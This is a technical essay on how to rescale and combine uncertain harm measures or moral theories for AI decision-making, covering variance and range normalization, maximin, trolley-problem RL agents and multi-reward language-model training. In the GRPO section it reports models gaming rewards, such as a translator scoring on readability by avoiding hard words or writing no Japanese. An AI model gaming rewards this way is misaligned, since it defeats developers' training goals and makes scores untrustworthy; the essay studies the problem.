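This argument assumes finitely many equally weighted options and straight-line distance. If distance is the sum of the differences along each axis, the nearest uniform point to both measures is (3, 3, 3). W is 10 away and D is 5 away, and equalizing these distances gives the mean absolute deviation from the median. If distance is the largest single difference, the result is the range method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously right. It is distinctive in treating all directions in the space alike, but the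 axes stand for separate options, and it is unclear why a decision rule should depend on the directions between them.

Their second argument uses the idea of *voting power*, the chance that one vote decides an election if every way the other people could vote is equally likely. Suppose we know nothing about how credence is divided among theories, and we add a tiny amount to theory T. This changes the choice between options A and B only if the other credence was almost evenly balanced between them. The bigger the difference between A and B on T, the less even the balance has to be, so the chance of a change is proportional to |T(A) − T(B)|. To give every theory the same average chance over all pairs of options, we rescale each theory by its mean absolute difference between options.

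But changing a decision about a pinprick matters less than changing one about a million deaths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore multiply the chance of changing the choice by the resulting gain according to T. The gain is also |T(A) − T(B)|, so each pair contributes the square of the difference, and the average of these squares is twice the variance. Theories have equal say in this sense only if their variances are equal, provided that the same normalization is used to guide the decision and to measure the gain.

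The proof relies on two strong assumptions about ignorance: that swapping the labels of two options makes no difference to how the theories holding the rest of the credence are likely to rank them together, and that an option's chance of being available doesn't depend on which others are available. Neither assumption holds for harm, since almost any mixture of harm concepts will rank giving someone a glass of water above poisoning it, and an assistant can withhold a test result only when it could also disclose it. Without these assumptions, pairs of options that are often close rivals would count for more, and the argument would support neither variance nor the mean absolute difference.

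Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only method that both arguments can support. This advantage is modest, since either argument would support a different method if it were changed slightly.

### One decision or all decisions

The *reference set* is the set of options over which a normalization computes its statistics. *Narrow* normalization uses only the options in the decision at hand, as in the clinic table. *Broad* normalization uses all the decisions an agent might face, for example by equalizing the average variance across them.

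Narrow normalization can go round in circles. Take three theories and three options:

| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.4 | C, B, A |
| S | 0.3 | A, C, B |
| T | 0.3 | B, A, C |

If only two of the options are available, each theory's better option gets 1 and its worse option gets 0, whichever statistic one uses. The option favored by theories with more total credence then wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

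Narrow normalization also makes every decision equally important on every theory, although whether to lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, adds that Lockhart's version can lead people to choose a dominated course of action.

Narrow normalization by range or variance can favour a policy that does more expected harm on both of the theories you are unsure between. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) contains a case that shows this when its values are turned into harms. You have a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories, and you are about to learn something that will raise one of them to 0.6. You will then choose between a risky option and a safe one. The risky option does no harm on the theory that the news favours and 4 units on the other, while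 the safe option does 1 unit on both. Since there are only two options, narrow normalization by range or variance follows the more credible theory and picks the risky one, whatever the news. If the first theory is true, the news has a 0.6 chance of favouring it, so the expected harm of this policy is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 1 for always choosing the safe option. The figures are the same if the second theory is true.

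MacAskill and colleagues still tentatively prefer narrow normalization. They doubt that anyone could exploit an agent with cyclical choices. They also argue that if theories are truly incomparable, there is no fact about whether a decision's stakes are higher under one theory than another, so narrow normalization cannot get that wrong. One of their main reasons is that using broad normalization requires knowing where an option lies among all possible options, which nobody knows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Moral Uncertainty*, prefer broad normalization. They reply that they are looking for the correct standard for decisions, which need not be a procedure that anyone can follow.

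Broad normalization also needs a probability measure to weight the possible options. If the weights were the agent's current credences about which options it will face, the exchange rate would change whenever the agent learned something. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore use the agent's *fundamental prior*, meaning its credences before any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that what an agent should do now depends on the priors it once had.

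A designer could use a fixed collection of representative decisions instead. This is easy to compute and keeps the exchange rate constant, but someone has to judge which decisions are representative. For agents that act over many steps, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) suggests normalizing by the expected variance across time steps.

### Duplicates and irrelevant differences

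Variance depends on how one counts options. MacAskill and colleagues give this example, in which higher values are better:

| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Both theories have a variance of 54. Suppose we list two morally equivalent ways of doing D as separate options. The variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence. For someone with a credence of 0.39 in the first theory, the best choice changes from D to A, although only the list of options has changed. Both ranges stay at 18.

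MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a weight and dividing D's weight between its two versions. Gustafsson replies that this does not help when a new option becomes available that happens to have the same value as an old one on every theory, because the new option has its own weight and so changes the variance.

Stuart Armstrong worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord but came to a different conclusion. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he makes a broader case for the range. He considers five methods, not including the deviation from the median, and of these only the range is unaffected by duplicates. He also shows that variance and the mean absolute difference are sensitive to distinctions that are irrelevant on every theory, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal.

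His argument concerns whole policies, which specify a choice for every situation. Suppose an assistant will face one of two equally likely situations. Its choice makes a difference of 1 unit of W in one and 1 unit of D in the other. W and D have the same variance across the four possible policies, so *w* is 1. Now suppose the W situation comes in two equally likely versions, one with blue ink and one with black. Some policies now make the better choice for one colour and the worse choice for the other. This halves the variance of W, so *w* falls to 0.71. The best and worst policies are as good and as bad as before, so the range stays the same.

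Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' version of broad normalization avoids the ink problem because it averages the variance within each decision instead of taking the variance across whole policies. If a decision is split into two, each with half the probability, the two together contribute as much to that average as the original did. But this version is still open to Gustafsson's objection about new duplicates.

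The range avoids both problems because it depends only on the best and worst options, which is also why it fails in Sophie's case. Armstrong calls it the "dumbest" of the methods and doubts that the worst possible outcome should matter. He finds max-mean more appealing because it measures how much better the best policy is than a random one. A commenter on his post adds that variance has a practical advantage, since one can estimate it from a sample without searching through every policy for the extremes.

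### A fixed total for each theory

Range and variance give a theory the same total influence whether its options are nearly equal or far apart. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, tries to keep equal say while letting the stakes show. Each theory distributes the same sum *s* over the available options, as in elections where every voter can spread a fixed number of votes over the candidates. An option with an original value of *c*ₓ gets

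*C*ₓ = *c*ₓ × *s* / Σ*c*ᵢ

where no *c* may be negative. Theories that only rank options use equal steps, with 0 for the worst.

Suppose the choice is between a world of a trillion people with a wellbeing of 100 each and a world of a hundred people with 101 each. If each theory has *s* = 100 points to distribute, total utilitarianism gives nearly all of its points to the first world, while average utilitarianism gives about 49.75 to the first and 50.25 to the second. Total utilitarianism therefore determines the choice even when credence in it is fairly low. No theory can give an option more than *s* points, which limits the influence of absolutist theories.

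The method's weakness is that it depends on where each theory's zero is. Sophie's utilitarian theory might count only the people whose lives are at stake. Lying then gets all 100 points, and her 99% credence in utilitarianism easily outweighs her 1% credence in absolutism. But if the theory counts all eight billion people alive, both options get almost exactly 50 points, so her 1% credence in absolutism decides the outcome and she lets her family die. Leicht allows a zero to be chosen for theories without a natural one, and sees this choice as a way to represent their stakes.

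A harm version would rescale each concept's harm scores to the same total. The clinic's totals are 13 for W and 8 for D, so *w* is 13/8, or 1.63, and the assistant tells the patient in stages. If the designers adopt the stricter baseline that adds 8 to every D score, D's total rises to 32, *w* falls to 0.41, and the assistant withholds the result. A shift like this normally doesn't affect averaging, so fixing the sum removes one of averaging's main advantages over maximin.

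Leicht's method also gives more influence to a theory with one clear favourite, such as 97, 1, 1 and 1, than to one with a single bad option, such as 33, 32, 32 and 3. Leicht accepts this on the ground that the first theory gives stronger guidance about what to do. But a harm concept that rates one action as terrible and the rest as fine also gives strong guidance about which action to avoid.

### Rare catastrophes

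Most of an AI system's actions are harmless or nearly so, but a few could be disastrous. Suppose a designer normalizes a harm measure over a record of a million actions, half of which score 0 and half 1. The designer then replaces one of them with a catastrophe that scores 10,000.

| Statistic | Without the catastrophe | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 10,000 |
| Mean-min | 0.5 | 9,999.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 10.0 |
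| Mean absolute difference | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Max-mean | 0.5 | 0.51 |

One action in a million accounts for more than 99% of the first measure's variance. If a second measure has no catastrophes and its standard deviation stays at 0.5, ordinary harms on the first measure count a twentieth as much as they did before.

A defender of equal say could accept this. The first concept has less influence over everyday decisions because it has so much over catastrophic ones. In a choice between the catastrophe and an action that scores 1 on the second measure, the normalized harms are about 1,000 and 2, so a credence of just over 0.2% in the first concept is enough to prevent the catastrophe. This is a sensible way to share influence, but it makes the weight of everyday harms depend on how often such catastrophes occur, which nobody can estimate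 well. If they were four times as common, the standard deviation would double, and the remaining weight of ordinary harms on the first measure would halve.

The variance may be infinite. MacAskill and colleagues note that an unbounded theory has a finite variance only if extreme values become rare quickly enough. Suppose the share of actions that do more than *x* units of harm falls in proportion to *x*^−α. The variance is then infinite if α is 2 or less. At α = 1.5, for example, it is infinite even though harms above a given level become 1,000 times rarer when the level rises 100-fold. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation would give the concept no weight.

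The standard deviation of an actual record is always finite, but at α = 1.5 it keeps growing with the record's length, roughly tenfold for a record a million times as long. The exchange rate would therefore depend on when the designer stopped collecting data. The two methods based on absolute differences work as long as α is above 1. Capping the measure, for example at the death of everyone on Earth, makes every statistic finite, but the variance may then depend almost entirely on a guess about the risk of extinction.

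### Concepts on which almost nothing is harmful

Suppose an assistant is choosing between two wordings of an email. One is slightly more misleading, by 2 units of D, and the other will briefly annoy the reader, a difference of 0.001 units of W. Narrow normalization treats these two differences as equal. If the annoyance were exactly zero, W would have no influence, because both options would have the same W score and there would be nothing to rescale. But any difference above zero, even a rounding error, gives W its full weight.

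Normalizing over all the decisions an assistant could face largely avoids this problem. Some of those decisions involve serious injury, so the standard deviation of W is much larger than 0.001 and a moment's annoyance stays negligible. This works only if the reference set includes those serious cases. If the assistant only writes emails and the designer normalizes over the assistant's past decisions, small annoyances may be the worst harms in the record.

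Some concepts count almost nothing as harmful in any decision. Such a concept might count only the loss of a limb as harm. Broad normalization stretches its few nonzero scores, so losing a limb becomes extremely bad. On the equal-say view this is right, because the concept has no influence on other decisions. But someone who adopts such a concept may simply think there is less harm in the world than other people do, and normalized scores cannot represent that opinion.

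### Where to put zero

Rescaling harm measures to equal variance gives them a common unit but not a common zero. Averaging and minimax regret work without a common zero, but maximin needs one because it compares levels of harm across measures. MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of averaging and set aside comparisons of levels, so a designer who wants to use maximin has to add a rule for setting the zero.

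Statisticians usually set the mean to zero, which produces *z-scores*. An action's harm score then depends on how it compares with typical actions, so a serious harm hardly counts if such harms are common on that concept. Suppose that on a strict concept 90% of actions do 8 units of harm and the rest none, while on a lenient concept 10% do 8 units and the rest none. The standard deviations are equal, so the units need no adjustment. Action X does 8 units of harm on the strict concept and none on the lenient one. Action Y does none on the strict concept and 2 on the lenient one. If zero means no harm, the worst scores are 8 for X and 2 for Y, so maximin picks Y. The mean harms are 7.2 on the strict concept and 0.8 on the lenient one. Subtracting them makes the worst scores 0.8 for X and 1.2 for Y, so maximin picks X.

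Setting each concept's lowest score to zero gives the right answer here. But if the lowest score is taken over only the options available in the current decision, maximin becomes minimax regret, and removing an option that the assistant would never have chosen can change its choice. Taking the lowest score over all possible options avoids this, but a measure that counts benefits as negative harm may have no lowest score.

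The third option is to keep zero for "no harm". The formal measures of harm described earlier already have such a point, and people can discuss whether an action that scores zero harms nobody. But this zero moves with the baseline. In the clinic case with variance normalization, maximin selects telling the patient in stages under the original baseline, but telling her everything at once if the stricter baseline adds 8 to each D score. Setting the mean or the lowest score to zero would cancel that shift. For harm, "no harm" still seems the best of the three, because a designer can argue for a baseline, whereas the mean depends on which other actions happen to be in the reference set.

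Even with a zero in place, the case for rescaling by variance is weaker under maximin. The voting-power argument is based on how much a little extra credence in a theory changes the decision. Under maximin, extra credence in a concept already on the list changes nothing, so that argument gives no reason to equalize variances.

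## How the choice of scale changes which actions are avoided

For the clinic's three actions, equal ranges and equal variances give almost the same exchange rate *w* between deception (D) and lost wellbeing (W), 2 and 2.04, and at either rate averaging and maximin both have the assistant tell the patient in stages. The agreement does not survive small changes to the list of actions. (The clinic figures below are calculations from its invented scores, not published results.)

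### A message the assistant would never send

Suppose the assistant's software could also send a false alarm, a message saying the patient has a far worse illness than the test found. The false alarm scores 40 on W and 6 on D. Each of the other three actions does better than it on both measures, so no one following either rule would choose it.

Adding it to the list still changes the choice. The range of W rises from 10 to 40 and the range of D only from 5 to 6, so *w* rises to 6.67, or to 6.92 with equal variances. Under both rules, the assistant now tells the patient everything at once. The distress this causes now spans a quarter of the range of W instead of all of it. The other four statistics described earlier give values of *w* from 3.8 to 10.7, which all lead to the same switch.

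A false all-clear is also unusable, because telling the patient the truth at once dominates it, but it has the opposite effect. It might score 10 on W, because she learns the truth on Monday anyway, and 30 on D.

| Options used to set the scale | *w*, equal ranges | *w*, equal variances | Choice under both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three actions | 2 | 2.04 | Tell in stages |
| With the false alarm | 6.67 | 6.92 | Tell at once |
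| With the false all-clear | 0.33 | 0.37 | Withhold |

Anyone who controls the list of options can therefore get any of the three results without changing the scores of the real candidates. Even with an honest designer, how the assistant treats a real patient depends on an estimate of how upset she would be by a false alarm that it will never send. With equal ranges, averaging switches to telling at once if the false alarm's W score is above 14, and maximin switches if it is above 20.

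### What happened to earlier patients

Computing the variances over a fixed record removes the dependence on today's list. Suppose each clinic's record holds 100 past options. At one clinic, W was 10 for one option and 0 for the rest, while D was 5 for half the options and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations are 0.995 and 2.5, so *w* is about 0.40, and the assistant withholds the result under both rules. At a second clinic, W was 10 for half the options and D was 5 for one, with both 0 otherwise. Here *w* is about 10, and the assistant tells the patient everything at once under both rules. The two assistants have the same definitions, credences and scores, but they treat the same patient in opposite ways because their clinics' past options differed.

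Setting the ranges equal would give *w* = 2 for both records, since the range ignores how often a score occurs. The mean absolute difference does worse than variance here. It barely changed when one catastrophe was added to a record of a million actions, but for these two records it gives values of 0.08 and 50.5.

Each deception counts for less as deception becomes more common in the record, until it appears half the time. Someone who wants each concept to have equal influence can defend this, because otherwise a concept that bears on half of all options would have far more influence than one that bears on a hundredth of them. But a designer may have added D to the list precisely because assistants like this one often mislead people, and the normalization then leaves only a small penalty for doing so.

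### Compromises that averaging never selects

A designer who is unsure about *w* might try many values and see which action each one selects. Averaging never selects some reasonable actions, whatever the value of *w*. Suppose telling the patient in stages scores 4 on both measures instead of 3. Its expected harm is then 2 + 2*w*, compared with 2.5*w* for withholding and 5 for telling at once. It is less harmful than withholding only if *w* is above 4, and less harmful than telling at once only if *w* is below 1.5, so averaging never selects it. Maximin selects it at every value of *w* between 0.8 and 2.5. At *w* = 1, for example, the worst scores are 4 for telling in stages, 5 for withholding and 10 for telling at once.

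A graph with W on one axis and D on the other shows why. A straight line runs from withholding, at (0, 5), to telling at once, at (10, 0). The old score for stages, (3, 3), lies on the side of the line with less harm, and the new score, (4, 4), lies on the side with more. Finding the action with the lowest average for a given *w* amounts to sliding a ruler, tilted according to *w*, up from zero harm until it touches an action. At any tilt, the ruler touches one of the two ends of the line before it reaches (4, 4).

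Engineers face this problem when they design for several goals at once. They call the set of non-dominated options the *Pareto frontier*. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) sets out the standard theorems. If every weight is positive, a weighted sum always picks a non-dominated option. But if the frontier is not convex, it has dents, and no choice of weights will select an option that lies in a dent.

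Judging actions by their weighted worst score avoids this problem. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) states that under this rule, which engineers call the weighted Chebyshev method, an action is optimal for some positive weights if and only if no alternative beats it on every measure. The proof is short when all scores are positive. Dividing each measure by an action's own score on that measure makes the action's worst score 1. Another action could have a lower worst score only by beating it on every measure.

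Two qualifications matter for harm. Maximin needs a tie-breaker, because a dominated action can have the same worst score as the action that dominates it. The zeros of the scales also have to be low enough. With the lenient baseline that lowers every D score by 3, telling at once scores 10 on W and −3 on D, and stages (starting from its original scores) scores 3 and 0. Stages then has the lower worst score whatever *w* is, so maximin never selects telling at once.

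Moving the zeros alone can also determine which option is chosen. De Weer and colleagues recommend Pascoletti and Serafini's method, which in effect fixes the exchange rates, subtracts a reference point from the scores and minimizes the worst remainder. They cite a theorem that moving the reference point alone can reach every option that no alternative beats on all measures. Under maximin, designers who fix *w* but leave the baselines open have therefore settled very little about which option is chosen.

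Averaging misses (4, 4), but that may not count against it. If the assistant withheld the result with probability 0.7 and told the patient at once with probability 0.3, the average scores would be 3 on W and 3.5 on D, both better than 4. Maximin applied to these averages would also select the lottery. Allowing lotteries fills in every dent in the frontier, which removes the difference between the rules. But each patient would still get one of the two extremes, and a clinic might reasonably refuse to choose by lot which patients to withhold the result from. If so, it has a reason to prefer telling patients in stages, and no value of *w* can express that reason under averaging.

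Dents are not rare, at least in engineering. De Weer and colleagues looked for the best trade-offs between pairs of goals, such as the volume of a structure and the maximum stress in it, and found frontiers with dents and gaps where earlier work had often reported smooth convex curves. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested agents that learn by trial and error. On a dented frontier, linear weighting found only extreme solutions. The Chebyshev method found several more, but not all of them, so a learning agent may not achieve what the theorem guarantees.

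Designers can easily build this blind spot into a tool without noticing. *ParetoChat* (2026) describes a system that lets managers at the delivery company JET ask in plain words for a different balance between delays and couriers' travel time. JET's optimizer accepts only weights and strict priorities, so the system turns a request for something "between" two earlier solutions into a new set of weights. The optimizer will find a compromise that lies in a dent in the trade-off curve only by accident.

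### Credence and scale act as one number

Averaging multiplies each D score by both the exchange rate and the credence in D. Dividing the expected harm by the credence in W does not change the ranking, and leaves W + *r*D, where

*r* = *w* × *c*_D / *c*_W

and *c*_W and *c*_D are the two credences. They and the exchange rate affect the choice only through *r*. The switching points found earlier for *w* with equal credences, 1.5 and 2.33, are therefore switching points for *r* whatever the credences. With equal ranges, adding the false alarm to the list thus has the same effect as keeping *w* at 2 and raising the credence in D from 50% to 77%. Nobody would accept a useless message as evidence about the nature of harm.

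Suppose one assistant has a credence of 0.5 in D and *w* = 2, a second has 0.2 and *w* = 8, and a third has 0.8 and *w* = 0.5. In each case *r* is 2, so under averaging they make the same choice in every situation, and no one could tell them apart by auditing their behaviour. New evidence does not separate them either, because evidence that is twice as likely if D is the right concept doubles the odds on D, and so doubles *r*, for all three. Under maximin, which ignores credence, the first tells the patient in stages, the second tells her at once, and the third withholds the result.

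This equivalence creates a difficulty for a recent proposal to let credences vary with context. Szabo and Modgil imagine FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a patient in the right-hand room or a stock of insulin in the left-hand room. The utilitarian case for saving the insulin depends on a forecast that the blockade will last, which a small robot cannot make reliably. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, but only when FROBO evaluates the left-hand room, and then rescale the credences for that room to add up to 1.

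In the paper's first example, the adjustment does not change the choice. Utilitarianism scores the insulin 1 and the patient 0, while deontology scores them 0 and 3. With initial credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the patient has the higher expected score before the adjustment, 1.2 to 0.6, because deontology's scores are larger.

Their second example is more troubling. It replaces deontology with a theory that follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences elsewhere. Higher numbers are better:

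| | Insulin: credence | Insulin: score | Patient: credence | Patient: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank saving the insulin above saving the patient, yet FROBO saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of rules, and they accept it as a version of Simpson's paradox. The classic case is Berkeley's admissions, where women did better than men department by department but worse overall, because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, the insulin's score comes mostly from the theory that gives low scores, while the patient's comes mostly from the theory that gives high scores.

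The comparison explains the arithmetic but does not justify the choice. Since credence and scale act as one number, giving each action its own credences is equivalent to measuring each action on its own scale. Raising the second theory's credence from 0.4 to 0.87 for the patient has the same effect as keeping it at 0.4 and raising the score from 3 to 6.5. The ranking by average also comes to depend on each theory's baseline. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores leaves its preference as strong as before, but the insulin now wins by 1 to 0. It would be safer to account for the doubt about the blockade in the scores, by lowering the number of lives FROBO expects the insulin to save. A context that shifts the credences equally for all actions would also be harmless, because an action that is worse on every theory would still lose.

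### Trolley problems on a grid

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman reported an early test of normalization in machines, which they ran at Uber AI Labs. They describe their work as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning. Their agents were small neural networks that moved around a grid while a runaway trolley approached a group of *X* people, with *X* from 1 to 10. An agent could divert the trolley by standing on a switch. In some versions, it could also push a large man in front of the trolley or trigger a "doomsday" event. The table shows how two theories score the outcomes, where higher scores are better.

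| Problem | Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Divert the trolley into one person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |
| Double | Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| | Divert the trolley into two people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert the trolley into one person | −1 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |
| | Trigger doomsday | −300 | −10 |

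Averaging these numbers makes the choice depend on the unit used for deontology's scores. In the classic problem with equal credences, the agent should divert the trolley if *X* is above 2. Multiplying deontology's scores by 10 does not change its preferences, but it raises this threshold to 11. Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed in training that such a change alters what the agent does.

Their remedy, *variance voting*, adapts variance normalization to agents that act over many steps. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the total choiceworthiness that theory *i* expects from taking action *a* in situation *s*, if the agent then continues with its current policy. Let μᵢ(*s*) be the average of *Q*ᵢ over the *k* actions available in *s*. The variance for the theory is

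σᵢ² = E_s[(1/*k*) Σ_a (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*))²]

where the expectation covers the situations that the agent meets under its policy. In each situation the agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ *c*ᵢ (*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − μᵢ(*s*)) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when all actions have the same value under a theory. Each theory's effective weight is its credence divided by its standard deviation, so credence and scale again combine into a single factor.

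Variance voting gave the same result whichever unit deontology used. Its result also depended on the stakes, favoring diverting the trolley more readily as *X* rose. With two options, narrow normalization always follows the more credible theory, so its result could not depend on the stakes in this way. In the double problem, variance voting favored the compromise of diverting the trolley into two people when the credences were fairly close.

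It failed in the third problem. Neither theory favours doomsday, and the agent never chose it, but adding the option made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. As with the clinic's false alarm, a terrible option stretches one measure more than the other. A rough calculation can treat each problem as a single choice, with *X* equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10. To divert the trolley from ten people, the agent then needs a credence in utilitarianism of 37% without the doomsday option and 78% with it.

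One could delete dominated options before computing the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that a third theory that ranks doomsday highly would bring the option back, however little credence it had. In the clinic case, suppose someone gives 0.1% credence to the view that the worst harm is a missed appointment. The false alarm is then no longer dominated, because a terrified patient will certainly turn up on Monday.

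They also tried *Nash voting*, which needs no variances. Each theory has its own trained agent with a fixed budget of votes to cast for or against actions during an episode, and the action with the highest credence-weighted vote wins. The doomsday option did not affect this method, but the method had two other faults. First, in the classic problem, the theory with more credence won whether one person or ten were on the track, because neither agent gained anything by saving votes. The stakes began to matter when each episode contained two trolley problems and the agents had no information about the stakes of the second, because they then held some votes back. Second, in the double problem, Nash voting always chose one theory's top-ranked action over the compromise, apart from minor artefacts of training. It did sometimes compromise when the agents had trained without information about which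 opponent they faced, since they could then plan less precisely against each other.

In a further experiment, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Under deontology, the lie is a mild wrong and the push a serious one. With ordinary Q-learning, the agent often lied and then did not push, which is worse than doing nothing under deontology and no better under utilitarianism. The utilitarian scores overrated the lie because they were calculated as if the agent would also follow utilitarianism at the next step. Scoring each action by what the combined policy would do next removed the error.

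### A policy that changes its own scale

Since σᵢ² is calculated over the situations the agent meets, a change in behaviour changes the exchange rate between the theories, which can change the behaviour again. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which the agent's behaviour never settles. Two theories have equal credence, and the agent's first choice is worth 100 points to one or the other. In the second choice, both theories favour the same action, but the stakes are 20 points for the theory favoured by the first choice and 4 for the other. The favoured theory then has a variance of 1,300, and the other has 1,252. The other theory's votes now count for slightly more, so the agent reverses its first choice. That swaps the variances, and the agent reverses again. A policy that made the first choice at random would be stable, but their algorithm produces only deterministic policies. In their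 trolley experiments, the variances did settle.

### The same problems in language-model training

Developers of language models have since widely adopted variance normalization, mostly to stop one training signal from dominating the others. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them. It subtracts the group's mean from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and reinforces the answers whose results are above zero. Developers with several rewards, such as for accuracy and readability, often add them up before normalizing.

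Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that when rewards are added together, the one with the largest variance dominates. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98. When they used ordinary GRPO to train a small Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese, it learned to score well on readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and in one example it wrote no Japanese at all. *MO-GRPO* divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71. A language model judge preferred the resulting translations to those of the untrained model 69% of the time, compared with 36% for translations from ordinary GRPO.

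This is variance voting with equal credences, except that it sets the scale separately for each prompt, so like any narrow normalization it ignores how much is at stake. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a related problem with a single reward. When the reward is noisy, dividing by the standard deviation hides the true size of the differences between answers, and skipping that step improved both the quality and the variety of the model's writing.

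Equal variances do not guarantee equal influence on the trained model either. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalize each reward separately, then let developers multiply the results by weights, which act as credences. They found that if one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often pursues the easy one whatever the weights. It worked better to grant the easy reward only to answers that met a threshold on the hard one. So a model may not learn the behaviour that would score best under the chosen credences and scale.

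The problem of a moving scale has also recurred. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, trained a model to answer medical questions and found that the means and variances of their rewards shifted quickly as the model changed, which made training unstable. They now measure both on the model's answers before this training begins and keep them fixed. They also tried continually adjusting the weights so that every reward contributed equally. The model learned formatting quickly, so the system shifted weight from formatting to harder skills. The model's formatting then got worse, and the weights swung back. Weights based on difficulty, risk and overlap between rewards were steadier, and on 100 hard cases they led to 9 severe errors instead of 21.

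Freezing the statistics stops a policy from changing its own scale, but it ties the scale to the original model's behavior. If that model rarely caused serious harm, the standard deviation is small and each later harm counts heavily. Xu and colleagues also cap normalized scores, for example at five standard deviations from the mean, so that outliers cannot dominate. In a harm measure, those outliers are the catastrophes, and with a cap of five, a harm of a thousand standard deviations would count the same as a harm of five.

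## Where the scale comes from in learned harm scores

The clinic's designers made up their scores, but developers of AI systems usually get theirs from trained models. The training method determines what the unit and zero of those scores mean.

### What raters' choices reveal

A *reward model* is usually a language model that developers have modified to give each answer a single score. The training data are mostly comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the standard method relies on a statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If *r* is the score, the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

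P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−[*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)])

Training adjusts the scores until the raters' actual choices are as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to both, such as 7, leaves every predicted choice the same, so the data cannot determine that constant. It can also differ from prompt to prompt, because raters never compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) considers adding comparisons across prompts, which would leave only one undetermined constant per model. The constants of two separately trained models would still be unrelated.

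Doubling the scores does change the predictions, so the data do fix a unit. A gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer the better answer, and a gap of 2 means that 88% do. To see what this unit measures, suppose each answer has a true quality *u*, and raters judge the difference in quality with a random error of typical size *s*. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, a rater prefers *a* with probability 1 / (1 + e^−[*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)]/*s*). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from assumptions of this kind. Setting the two formulas equal gives

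*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = [*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)] / *s*

A gap in scores is therefore a gap in quality divided by the raters' inconsistency.

Reward model scores learned from pairwise comparisons work well for ranking answers but poorly for measuring severity. Suppose 99% of raters agree that advice leading to a paper cut is worse than advice leading to no injury. The gap between the two scores is ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6. Now suppose one of two treatment plans will kill several more patients, but the flaw is hard to spot and only 60% of raters pick the better plan. That gap is 0.4, so the gap for the paper cut is about 11 times as large. Where comparisons are equally hard, a bigger difference in severity should produce more agreement, so the scores contain some information about severity, but they also depend on how easy the harm is to see.

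A change in how consistently raters judge can also change the unit. Suppose one reward model is trained on judgements about wellbeing and another on judgements about deception, and their scores are proportional to the clinic's W and D, with *w* at 1. The designers then give the deception raters clearer guidelines, which halves their inconsistency. Every gap in D doubles and *w* rises to 2, so averaging now selects telling the patient in stages instead of withholding the result, even though nobody has changed their mind about how bad deception is.

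### Arbitrary constants and the worst score

Averaging needs only comparable units, so the free constants do not matter to it. Taking the worst score over several models needs comparable levels too, which pairwise choices do not supply. Here are two reward models' scores for two answers, with higher scores better:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 2 with 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 0 | 3 |
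| Answer B | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The two versions of Model 2 fit the raters' choices equally well. Under the first, the worst scores are 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. Under the second, they are 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. The average favours B by one point under both.

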